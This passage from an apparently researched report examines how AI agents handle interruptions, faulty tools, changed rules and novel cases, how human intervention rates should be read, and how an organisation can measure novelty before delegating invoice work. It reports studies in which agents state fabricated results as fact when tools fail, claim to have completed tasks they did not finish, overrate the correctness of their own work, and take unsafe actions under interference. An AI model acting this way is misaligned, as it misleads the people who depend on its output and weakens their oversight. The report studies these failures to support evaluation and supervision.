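Newer models also do worse when interrupted. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, six using GPT-5.5 and one using Claude Opus 4.8, on web and phone tasks with 42 kinds of interference. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts in each condition. All seven agents passed fewer tasks with interference. The best web agent's success rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, while that of another agent using the same model fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. The software around the model therefore affects what share of its successes an agent loses to interference.

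Timing problems, such as delays and incoming calls, reduced the success rate the most, by 35% relative to runs without unexpected events. Misleading or contradictory content reduced it by 27%, unexpected responses to the agent's actions by 23%, and changes in appearance by 16%. The agents could take at most 10 actions per attempt, which may have made interruptions unusually harmful.

The interference also led agents to take unsafe actions, which may not show up in a count of completed tasks. Claude's computer-use agent avoided every unsafe action and consequence on the researchers' list in 98.6% of runs without interference, but in only 78.6% of runs with it.

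A pop-up makes an agent fail much more often if the agent cannot just close it. D-GARA compared interruptions that had a "Close" button with ones that offered only the harder choice, such as "Install Now". Of the tasks that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, had completed without interruption, it completed 96% when it could close the pop-up and 41% when it could not. For AgentCPM-GUI-8B, another small model, the figures were 82% and 9%. Both models are old, but the result suggests that tests with easily closed pop-ups understate how often agents fail when an interruption requires real work.

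### Broken tools

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, introduced faults into the tools that agents call through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to software. They based the mix of faults on problems reported in 1,774 public software projects. Their agents used two sizes of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in three harnesses. Across 25 tasks with three repeats, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when tools were faulty.

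More than 90% of the runs with faulty tools still finished, so monitoring only for crashes would have missed most of the damage. The test was harsh because 91% of the faults used were permanent. Iannillo and colleagues note that people are more likely to report persistent faults, so everyday faults are probably milder on average.

### Adapt, stop or carry on wrongly

An agent that encounters an unexpected event can find another way to do the task, stop and ask for help, or carry on and produce a wrong result. If it stops, a clerk has to spend some time helping, but a wrong result may go unnoticed.

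Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents did each. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a small web service, each designed with another route to the right answer. They ran the tasks 2,100 times, each time with one of nine kinds of fault. The agents had nobody to ask, so stopping meant reporting the problem or giving no result.

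| Agent's model | Right answer | Stopped or gave no result | Wrong answer stated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 55% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 18% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 27% | 6% |
| All four | 46% | 37% | 17% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 had similar success rates, but Haiku gave a confident wrong answer more than three times as often.

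The kind of fault affected the results more than the choice of model did. When the system refused access to a file, the agents stopped in 78% of runs and gave a wrong answer in 15%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they stopped in 22% and gave a wrong answer in 38%. In one such run, an agent received half the rows of a sales file and reported total revenue of $32,000, but the true figure was $48,750. The 38% is probably too low, because the fault left the data unchanged in more than a quarter of the runs where it fired.

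These shares come only from runs with a fault, so some of the wrong answers might have occurred anyway. A further experiment by Kaynar and colleagues addresses this by changing only the tool's reply at a fixed point in the task. Agents gave a wrong answer in 16% of runs when the reply said the data was unavailable, and in 35% when it contained misleading partial data. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its five agent set-ups passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly, but 4.8 when it returned bad data.

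The bankrupt supplier's notice would produce no error message either, so agents may be especially likely to wrongly carry on in novel cases like this.

Simple precautions helped least when part of the data was missing without an error message, which is also when wrong answers were most common. An instruction never to invent data cut wrong answers from 17% to 14% overall, but did not help with partial data (38% before, 40% after). Adding a second model to supervise the agent cut wrong answers to 11% overall, but only from 38% to 32% for partial data. The supervisor started checking the agent's steps only after an error appeared, and partial data produced no error. Written reasoning seems to help agents notice problems, since wrong answers rose to 26% when Kaynar and colleagues removed it.

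Agents on altered websites also reported success on tasks they had not completed. Under the double-click rules, agents in StressWeb reported completing up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they actually had. In D-GARA, GPT-4o reopened an app after a crash but pressed the search button without retyping the search term, apparently acting as if the term it had typed before the crash was still there.

### Rules that change midway

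A change in procedure can make an agent's experience a disadvantage. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) follows 20 models through sequences of tasks in 18 simulated environments, with 26 changes during the sequences. The researchers measured how much better an agent scored when it could use experience from earlier tasks. This advantage fell by about 36 points on the first task affected by a change. By the fourth affected task, it had recovered almost completely from changes to the environment's structure, but was still about nine points lower after changes to tools.

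Learning from a few examples helps when a new procedure applies to every later case. It helps much less with rare types of case, where the agent's first attempt matters most because the same type may not appear again for a thousand invoices.

Agents may also learn of a change without applying it properly. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) compares agents that had an outdated policy with agents that had the updated one, on tasks where the change mattered. In the 44 comparable pairs of runs, the updated policy reduced the number of runs with a forbidden action from 40 to 16. But only 10 of the other 28 runs with the updated policy completed the task. Updating the instructions would therefore prevent many errors like the $45,000 invoice error, where an agent followed an outdated approval limit, but some of the work might still go undone.

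Agents miss some kinds of change more often than others. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents had to work out how a simulated environment behaved, and its rules changed partway through. In 17.7% of episodes, they recognised that new factors had replaced old ones but missed that a familiar factor now had the opposite effect. In 4.1%, they recognised the opposite effect but missed the replacement.

### Whether newer models lose less

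Newer models succeed more often when something goes wrong, partly because they succeed more often in general. To show that they cope better with surprises, a study would need to find that unexpected events reduce their success rate less than they reduce that of older models.

In the widest comparison across model generations, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and customer service. Most models, old and new, performed nearly as well with inserted tool faults or changed data formats as without them, so newer models had little room to do better.

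The fault test was also mild. The software triggered a fault on 20% of tool calls but retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries would fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a fault reached the agent on about 2% of calls. The high scores therefore don't show that agents can handle frequent faults.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall robustness on the general assistant tasks improved somewhat over time. However, that score also includes tolerance of reworded instructions, which are not really unexpected events, and this is where the models differed most.

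In StressWeb, OpenAI's o4-mini lost an average of 13 points across the six altered versions, while the newer GPT-5.2 lost 16. The two models differ in more than age, so this is weak evidence about newer models in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 is much newer than Llama 3.1 70B and recovered from tool faults almost twice as often, but both gave confident wrong answers in about 19% of runs. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, the larger gpt-oss model kept no greater share of its clean score than the smaller one.

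There is thus little evidence so far that the same unexpected event reduces newer models' performance less than older models'. None of these comparisons includes the models released since the summer of 2026, which may do better.

### Damage per surprise and number of surprises

Researchers decide how often surprises occur in these experiments. For example, 200 of the 5,318 computer tasks in *GUI-Robust* (2025) contain something abnormal. Iannillo and colleagues inserted different faults in the proportions found in public reports, but did not measure how often tools fail.

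The expected number of extra failures is the number of novel cases multiplied by the drop in success rate on those cases. Suppose an agent's success rate is 40 percentage points lower on novel invoices than on ordinary ones. In a department that receives 20 novel invoices a month, this causes eight extra failures a month. An agent whose success rate drops only 10 points would cause 20 extra failures in a department that receives 200. A manager who knew only the experimental results would expect fewer extra failures in the second department. The manager would also need to use each department's records to estimate how often novel invoices arrive, and then consider how serious each failure is.

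The multiplication also works only if the inserted surprises resemble real ones. Researchers can insert only events they have thought of, and most of these are exceptions with a known remedy, such as a low battery. Researchers also tend to choose surprises that an agent can overcome. The interruptions in OSWorld-Noisy, a test in *ENVS* (2026), can distract or delay an agent but never make a task impossible. A real novel case may be impossible to solve without a human, and an agent that always looks for a workaround would then do worse than one that stops.

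Other choices could make the experiments too harsh or too easy. One version of the StressWeb sites did not respond to 35% of clicks, which is rare for a working website. But Bai and colleagues mostly tested one kind of disturbance at a time, while a real website may have a pop-up, a slow connection and a new layout on the same day.

Researchers can take unexpected events from records of real problems, as Iannillo and colleagues did, to rely less on imagination. But people report only the problems they notice, so faults that led to a plausible wrong answer are likely to be missing from these records.

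## Usage logs and surveys of deployed AI agents

People using deployed agents bring their own work and intervene when they see a reason to, unlike participants in experiments. They intervened in 5% to 9% of one coding agent's turns, and in more than half of the longer tasks that agents completed successfully for OpenAI's researchers. The first figure is a share of turns and the second is a share of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. Many of the interventions also had nothing to do with an unfamiliar case.

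### Interruptions and questions in a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. It divides the work into turns, each of which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a single programming task may take many turns.

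Users who had completed about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The share of tasks with at least one interruption must be higher. For 20-turn tasks, it would be 64% and 85%, respectively, if interruptions were independent, and lower if they clustered in difficult tasks.

Experienced users interrupt more partly because they review fewer actions in advance. By default, Claude Code waits for the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Users who approve each action can reject a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. The interruption rate could therefore rise as users gain confidence, even if the agent and the work stayed the same.

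Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason the work stopped. These were the most common reasons.

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share of that group |
|---|---|---|
| User | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| User | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| User | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
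| User | The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| User | The user's requirements had changed | 5% |
| Agent | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Agent | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Agent | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Agent | To request missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| Agent | To get approval before acting | 11% |

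Novel cases seem most likely to be among the 32% of interruptions in which users supplied context or a correction. If that share is the same for new and experienced users, new users interrupt for this reason in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%. But these interruptions also include cases where the agent simply made a mistake or the user forgot to mention something. Some novel cases may also be among the third of interruptions that had less common reasons, which the table leaves out.

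The agent stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and users also interrupted it more often. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Anthropic found the opposite pattern in a second set of data, which covered 998,481 tool calls, or single actions such as running a program, by agents that its customers had built on its models. On the simplest tasks, 87% of the calls had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom. Human involvement can therefore rise or fall as work gets harder, depending on how people supervise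 agents and what researchers count.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so the decline in interventions more likely reflects a real improvement in the agent than inattention by users.

### What the builders of agents report

Surveys cover a wider range of work than one company's logs. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, analysed the 86 that described systems in regular use or a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the surveyed systems, 68% carried out at most 10 steps before a human intervened.

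Pan and colleagues present the 68% figure as a design choice, in which teams give up some of an agent's capability to keep it under control. It is not a failure rate, because an agent that drafts an insurance request in eight steps and then waits for a clinician's approval would be included even if every request were routine. It is also a share of systems, so an agent with a hundred users counts as much as one with a million.

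The survey reached people mainly through an agent conference, a meetup, an online course and professional networks, and the analysis leaves out projects that never reached a pilot. Pan and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data are from 2025, and teams may allow newer models to take more steps.

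The interviews show that drift affects these agents much as it affects RPA bots. Teams had tuned their instructions and tests to one model's behaviour, and a newer model could break the workflow even if it was more capable, so some teams kept old models running alongside the new ones. A human who steps in after such an upgrade may be handling a familiar case.

### Software development inside the laboratories

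OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on coding agents in the company's research organisation. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Interventions were this common even though AI laboratories have unusually skilled users and early access to the best models.

The share is much higher than for turns partly because the unit is a whole task. If each task would take a person six hours and interventions occur at a constant rate, a share of one half means about one intervention for every nine hours of human work that the agent replaces.

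OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The figure covers only successes, so it does not measure how often people intervened in tasks that still failed. OpenAI describes the interventions as steering and does not separate corrections of the agent from changes of plan by the researcher.

Google DeepMind's evidence is less specific. *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, and that some parts are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

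Humans can stay involved even when AI writes most of the code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates 75% of new code at Google and human developers then review it.

In a November interview, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help scientists build their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His account is consistent with continued human involvement, since an engineer can steer a change and still save most of the time it would have taken. It is harder to reconcile with the October finding of no significant acceleration, unless the situation changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu was using a looser standard.

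Review also takes up human time at Anthropic, where it has become the bottleneck in software development, according to another article from The Decoder. Reviewers at both companies read ordinary changes as well as unusual ones, so the time they spend depends mostly on how much code the agents produce.

### Customers who give up

Independently audited escalation rates from large customer service deployments are hard to find, even though customer service should be easier to measure, because a conversation either reaches a member of staff or does not. The big usage studies do not make up for the missing data. Customer service accounted for no more than a few percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample.

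Companies often report the share of conversations that end without a transfer to staff, and may count all of these as resolved. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations, of which 250 reach staff. Of the other 750, the agent solves the customer's problem in 600, and the customer gives up in 150. The company can report a 75% resolution rate even though the agent solved the problem in only 60% of conversations.

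Making the service worse can raise the reported rate. If the company makes the link to a human harder to find, 50 of the 250 customers who would have reached one may give up instead. The reported rate then rises to 80%, although the agent still solves 600 problems and fewer customers get help from staff.

Customers with novel problems may be especially likely to give up. An AI agent will probably give a useful answer to someone who has forgotten a password, but it may repeat the same standard instructions three times to someone trying to close a dead relative's account that the company opened under a misspelled name. If that customer leaves, the log will show a short conversation with no escalation.

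If that customer phones the next day, the company may record a new case and leave the first one marked as resolved. It could get a more accurate rate by linking repeat contacts across phone, email and chat, and by asking a random sample of customers whether their problem was solved. Counting repeat contacts alone would miss people who switched to another company.

### Why intervention is a poor measure of novelty

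Company rules can produce a high intervention rate even when no cases are novel. Suppose the accounts department from the earlier examples requires a manager to approve every payment above $10,000, and 100 of its 1,000 monthly invoices exceed that limit. The intervention rate is then 10%. If 20 invoices are novel and two of them exceed the limit, the manager sees only those two novel invoices, along with 98 familiar ones.

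Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. The agent also did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject, so the number of instructions the same agent needs for the same task could depend on the user.

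An intervention rate can also be far too low, because people step in only when they notice a problem. If an agent reads the bankrupt supplier's notice and pays the old account, the payment looks like any other. Requiring approval would help only if the manager read the notice carefully, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that users who must approve many actions in a row stop looking closely at them.

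Searching the logs afterwards with a model may also miss these cases. In the CoworkerBench experiment described earlier, four of five models missed most of the failed runs. Anthropic used Claude to classify its records because privacy rules prevented staff from reading them, although it compared the classifications with internal data where it could. Such a classifier can identify why a user interrupted, but it has much less evidence when an agent made a plausible mistake and nobody objected.

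Both low and high intervention rates can be misleading, and the errors don't necessarily cancel out. A department could halve its intervention rate by raising the approval limit to $20,000, but more novel invoices might then go through unnoticed.

### Easy work comes first

As with RPA bots, organisations usually start agents on easy work, especially where mistakes do little harm and are easy to catch. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they deployed agents internally first because errors there had milder consequences and people were available to supervise. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. Even agents that dealt with the public typically supported an expert who checked the results.

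Usage logs show a similar concentration. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic examined, and only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. Programmers can test new code and undo a bad change, but an accounts clerk cannot undo a payment to the wrong bank account. In Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026, the 10 most common kinds of task, out of more than 3,000, made up 24% of sampled conversations on its chat service, Claude.ai. The most common tasks were mainly coding.

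Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports a study in which more than half of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. But a consequential task can still be familiar and easy to check, such as fixing a known fault in a payment system.

The work that remains with people may be much harder for agents. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of its coding agents' output. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a recent study in which agents tackled the central question of an unpublished research paper and the paper's authors graded the results. The researchers found that such work remains challenging for agents, though they consider the findings tentative and want a larger sample. A low intervention rate on routine coding would therefore poorly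 predict how often people need to intervene in this kind of research.

As agents improve, organisations give them harder cases, which can raise the measured intervention rate. Suppose the accounts department gives an agent the bot's job from the earlier example, the simplest 700 of its 1,000 monthly invoices, and a clerk again has to help with 14 of them (2%). Clerks process the other 300, which are harder. The agent would have needed help with 120 of those (40%).

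The department then installs a better agent that needs help half as often on both kinds of invoice, and gives it all 1,000.

| | Old agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Help needed on 700 simple invoices | 14 (2%) | 7 (1%) |
| Help needed on 300 harder invoices | 120 (40%), had it received them | 60 (20%) |
| Invoices the agent actually receives | 700 | 1,000 |
| Measured intervention rate | 2% | 6.7% |
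| Invoices that need a clerk, including those the agent never receives | 314 | 67 |

The measured rate more than triples, even though the mix of incoming invoices has not changed and the number that need a clerk falls by nearly four-fifths. A manager who watched only the rate would wrongly conclude that the new agent was worse or that the invoices had become more unusual.

OpenAI's researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks to AI agents. Several teams at the company have held office hours to help researchers with technical problems, but attendance has declined in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. If agents now answer the routine questions, the questions that still reach human experts are probably harder on average, even if researchers run into no more unusual problems than before.

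Changes in usage logs can reflect a change in users as well as in tasks. The longest Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic suggests they shortened partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users used the agent differently.

Separating the results by difficulty removes much of this distortion. In the accounts department, it would show that the rate had halved for both kinds of invoice. OpenAI similarly groups tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and finds that success rates generally rose within the groups from January to July. But time is only a rough guide to difficulty and an even rougher one to novelty, since a six-hour task that researchers repeat every week is in the same group as a six-hour task that nobody has tried before.

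## Measuring novelty before handing a task to AI

An organisation can measure how much novelty a task contains before it deploys anything, using its own past cases. It can then test how often the AI flags a case of a new kind, and calculate from the two results whether the handover would pay. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of past cases.
2. Sort them into types by the action they need.
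3. Estimate the missing mass.
4. Test the AI on cases that arrived later.
5. Run the AI in parallel with people and compare the results.
6. Start with a limited range of cases, and decide in advance when to stop.

### Sampling and sorting past cases

The sample has to include cases that staff settled by telephone or email, because these are often the unusual ones. The accounts department from the earlier examples could list every invoice of the past year from its bank statements, inboxes and post, then draw 1,000 at random. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 were singletons, the only invoices of their type in the sample, and clerks settled 40 invoices outside the accounting software, including 30 of the singletons. Leaving out those 40 would lower the department's estimate of the missing mass from 6% (60 of 1,000) to 3.1% (30 of 960).

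Sampling from a whole year also reduces the problem of batches. If a new supplier sent five unusual invoices together, a sample of 1,000 from the year's 12,000 will usually include one or none of them, so the type rarely looks more common than it is.

Before sorting, the department should write down what belongs to each type. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits a collection of 400,000 scanned business documents that researchers use to train and test document software. The collection's creators sorted the documents into 16 categories but never published definitions. Larson and Leach found errors in about 10.5% of the labels, with rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Other researchers had used receipts and business cards to test how software handles new kinds of document, unaware that the collection already included both.

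Two clerks should label the invoices separately, each noting what action an invoice needs. A third person can then settle the disagreements and recheck every singleton. The overlap between the clerks gives a rough estimate of how many unusual invoices both missed. Suppose one clerk marks 50 invoices as needing unusual handling, the other marks 48, and 40 are on both lists. The second clerk found 80% of the first clerk's invoices, so the 48 are probably about 80% of all the unusual ones, for a total of 60. Together the clerks found 58, so they missed about two. The number missed is probably higher, since people with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

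If the counts match those in the earlier example, the missing mass is 6%, with a likely range of 4% to 8%. If the sample has no singletons, the interval given by the method in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) shrinks to exactly zero, which could lead a manager to conclude that nothing new will ever arrive. In that case, applying the rule of three to fresh invoices gives a more realistic upper limit.

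### Testing on later cases

Developers often test software on a random part of the same data they used to build it. This hides drift, because the training data come from the same weeks as the test data. *SEROA* (2026) tests three models that identify online services from encrypted network traffic. All three scored above 90% on a random split and about 75% on traffic recorded after the training data.

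Repeating the random split does not solve the problem. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) reports nearly identical results from 10 random splits of data from a Canadian ship. But in tests on later data, the model family that had done better on the random splits did worse than the other.

Testing on one later period may not be enough either. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of software that predicts clicks on advertisements, the models' measured accuracy was clearly higher on random splits than on one later day, but almost the same as on another later day.

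The accounts department can check its novelty estimate in the same way. It keeps its list of 150 known types unchanged and looks at the next 200 invoices. At a novelty rate of 6%, about 12 should be novel, and anything from 4 to 20 would be unsurprising. If clerks find 30, the work has probably changed, and the department should plan for a rate nearer 15%.

Recurring cases also raise test scores. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) warns that random splits can raise scores by putting the same users and applications in both training and test data. An accounts department should include recurring invoices, such as monthly rent, in the overall score because it will keep receiving them. But the department should report results for new suppliers separately, because a high overall score could hide poor performance on them.

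### Holding out whole types

The department can measure the detection rate by treating some known invoice types as new. It removes every trace of a type from the AI's instructions, examples and rules, then gives the AI invoices of that type and counts how many the AI flags.

The 60 singletons are especially useful for this test because each is the only invoice of its type among the 1,000. If the AI flags 54 of them, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%.

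The held-out types must also play no part in tuning the system. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (2026) withheld two to five of 11 signal types from all training and tuning data. The accounts department still needs some unfamiliar cases to set the point at which the AI flags an invoice. *FLIPS* (2026), a paper on identifying language models from their output, solves this by dividing the known models into 10 groups and treating each group in turn as unseen. The department could do this with some of its types and save others for the final measurement.

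The choice of held-out types can change the result considerably. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) finds that unfamiliar inputs are much harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones. The notice from the bankrupt supplier's trustee looks much like a supplier's ordinary change of bank details, so it is a better test for the invoice queue than a restaurant menu, which would be easy to detect.

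The test should also include ordinary invoices, because an AI that flagged every invoice would have a detection rate of 100% without saving the department anything.

### Confidence, surprise and distance

Many systems hand a case to a human when their confidence falls below a threshold. When software sorts documents into known types, its confidence usually reflects how strongly it favours one type over the others, not whether the document belongs to any of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of an image classifier trained on cats and dogs that confidently misclassifies an aeroplane. They tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the models also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Confidence was also too low on familiar photographs that showed several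 objects, because more than one label was correct.

AI agents can state their confidence in words, but they tend to overrate their work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents review solutions to 100 programming tasks and estimate the chance that each was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but the true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Agents rated 72% of the failed solutions at least 70% likely to be correct. This share fell to 45% when the researchers told them to look for bugs first.

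These models are no longer the newest, and training can improve an agent's estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched its later results. The model became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but not at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. The first skill is more useful for deciding which invoices need a clerk. The evidence comes from simple text-based environments, so it may not carry over to office work.

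Measures of surprise compare what happens with what a model predicted. The simplest, surprisal, is −log P(x), where P(x) is the probability the model gave to event x. With natural logarithms, an event with a 50% chance has a surprisal of 0.7 and one with a 1% chance has 4.6. Bayesian surprise measures how much an event changes the model's beliefs. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) applied both measures to Waymo's recordings of a car that suddenly cut in and another that braked abruptly during a turn. These two examples demonstrate the method but are too few to estimate a detection rate.

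Surprise is also an unreliable sign of novelty. An exact amount such as $4,817.36 is improbable, but an invoice for it may be routine. The trustee's notice, by contrast, may consist of standard legal phrases that a language model predicts easily. In one experiment, Li and colleagues found that a statistical model of familiar images got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar ones as they made it less accurate. A better model of normal work will therefore not necessarily be better at detecting new work.

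Outlier detection measures how far a case lies from known cases, using the features the software has learned. Li and colleagues trained a model to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether outlier detection could flag dogs as unfamiliar. The method scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the model to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that separate them. Software trained to find amounts and account numbers could likewise ignore the signature that distinguishes a court-appointed trustee from a supplier.

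Adding an "other" category helps only if the examples in it resemble what arrives later. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The model recognised bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026) found in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* that language models can do better with customers' requests to an automated assistant. They compared RoBERTa, a small language model, with Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained RoBERTa on examples of 150 request types and of requests outside those types, but gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only a list of the types.

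| System | Unfamiliar cases it flagged | Familiar cases it flagged by mistake | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 13 trained document classifiers | 40.5% | 5% | Larson and Leach |
| Four language models with a "none of the above" option | 3% to 64% | Unknown | Larson and Leach |
| RoBERTa | 58.1% | About 0.2% | Rodrigues and Vas |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.6% | About 3.5% | Rodrigues and Vas |

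The false-alarm rates in the last two rows follow from the scores Rodrigues and Vas published. Haiku's advantage comes partly from rejecting more requests overall, since it flagged about 15 times as many familiar ones as RoBERTa did. When Larson and Leach added dictionary definitions of the categories to gpt-oss-20b's instructions, the share of unfamiliar documents it rejected rose from 37% to 59%. They did not measure false alarms, so the definitions may only have made the model reject more documents, familiar or not.

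Careful labelling also improves detection. All of Larson and Leach's classifiers got better at telling familiar documents from unfamiliar ones after being retrained on corrected labels. The 40.5% in the table comes from a classifier trained on the original labels.

### Whether the handover pays

The department can now combine the novelty rate and the detection rate in a formula for the net value of giving one case to the AI:

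(1 − p)s − p[d·h + (1 − d)c]

Here p is the novelty rate, s is the saving on an ordinary case, d is the detection rate, h is the cost of having a human handle a flagged case, and c is the cost of an unflagged failure.

Suppose the AI saves $5 on an ordinary invoice, a clerk's work on a flagged one costs $10, and an unflagged failure costs $500. If 6% of invoices are novel, the savings average $4.70 per invoice. If the AI flags 90% of the novel invoices, they cost an average of $59 each, or $3.54 spread over all invoices, which leaves a gain of $1.16 per invoice. If it flags only 80%, the cost spread over all invoices rises to $6.48, and the department loses $1.78 per invoice.

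| Novelty rate | Net value at 80% detection | At 90% detection | At 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $0.48 | $2.44 | $3.42 |
| 6% | −$1.78 | $1.16 | $2.63 |
| 8% | −$4.04 | −$0.12 | $1.84 |

At a novelty rate of 6%, the department breaks even if the AI detects about 86% of novel invoices. It would lose 13 cents per invoice at Haiku's detection rate of 85.6%, and more than $13 at the document classifier's 40.5%. Both rates come from other kinds of work, so they only illustrate how sensitive the result is to the detection rate. The result also depends on the novelty rate, which is uncertain. With 90% detection, the department makes money if 4% of invoices are novel and loses slightly if 8% are.

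The formula assumes that the AI fails on every novel case it doesn't flag, and that it never flags or fails on an ordinary one. If the AI wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary invoices, the department would lose about 24 cents of savings per invoice, plus any extra time the clerks spent on them. If it failed on 1% of ordinary invoices, at $500 each, the failures would cost $4.70 per invoice, which is the entire saving. Clerks make mistakes too, so the department should count only the failures that the AI adds.

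The same reasoning applies to h. Clerks already handle novel invoices, and if each one costs the department $10 today, it would have paid that without the AI. The true benefit of the handover is then 60 cents per invoice higher than the formula gives.

An average cost of $500 could also mean that 99 failures cost almost nothing and the hundredth costs $50,000. A small company might reject that risk even if the formula gives a positive result.

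### When the AI can handle new types

Counts of novel cases can overstate a task's risk, because a general-purpose model may handle many new types correctly without flagging them. Rodrigues and Vas divided the 150 request types into two halves and trained a version of RoBERTa on only one. It was right on 96.8% of requests from that half and none from the other, because it could not output the other half's labels. Haiku was given a list of the relevant types with each request and was right on about 94% of requests in both halves.

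The decision can change if the AI correctly handles even a modest share of the novel invoices it fails to flag. At a detection rate of 80%, handling three in 10 of them correctly would eliminate the $1.78 loss. An AI that flags only half of the novel invoices but correctly handles four-fifths of the others would gain $1.52 per invoice, compared with $1.16 for one that flags 90% and fails on the rest. Comparing only their detection rates would make the first AI look much worse.

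This is a good reason to test the AI on held-out types, but not to assume it will cope with them. Haiku had the names of the new request types, which nobody can supply for types that have yet to arrive. On a narrow set of questions about flights, it was also right less often than RoBERTa (84.1% compared with 95.9%).

Other models vary widely in how well they handle documents that look unfamiliar. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested two models trained to read bank cheques on cheques from another source. One kept 87% of its original score, while the other, which had started higher, dropped 39 points. Every cheque in the second model's training data was from 2024, and it gave the same 2024 date for all 400 new ones. *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding* (El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) raised a document reader's score on unfamiliar layouts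 from 0.37 to 0.92, with no change in how unfamiliar the layouts were, by adding a separate program that finds the parts of a page.

The department should therefore record whether the AI flagged each held-out invoice, handled it correctly or handled it wrongly. The share it handled wrongly replaces 1 − d in the formula.

### Running the AI in parallel with clerks

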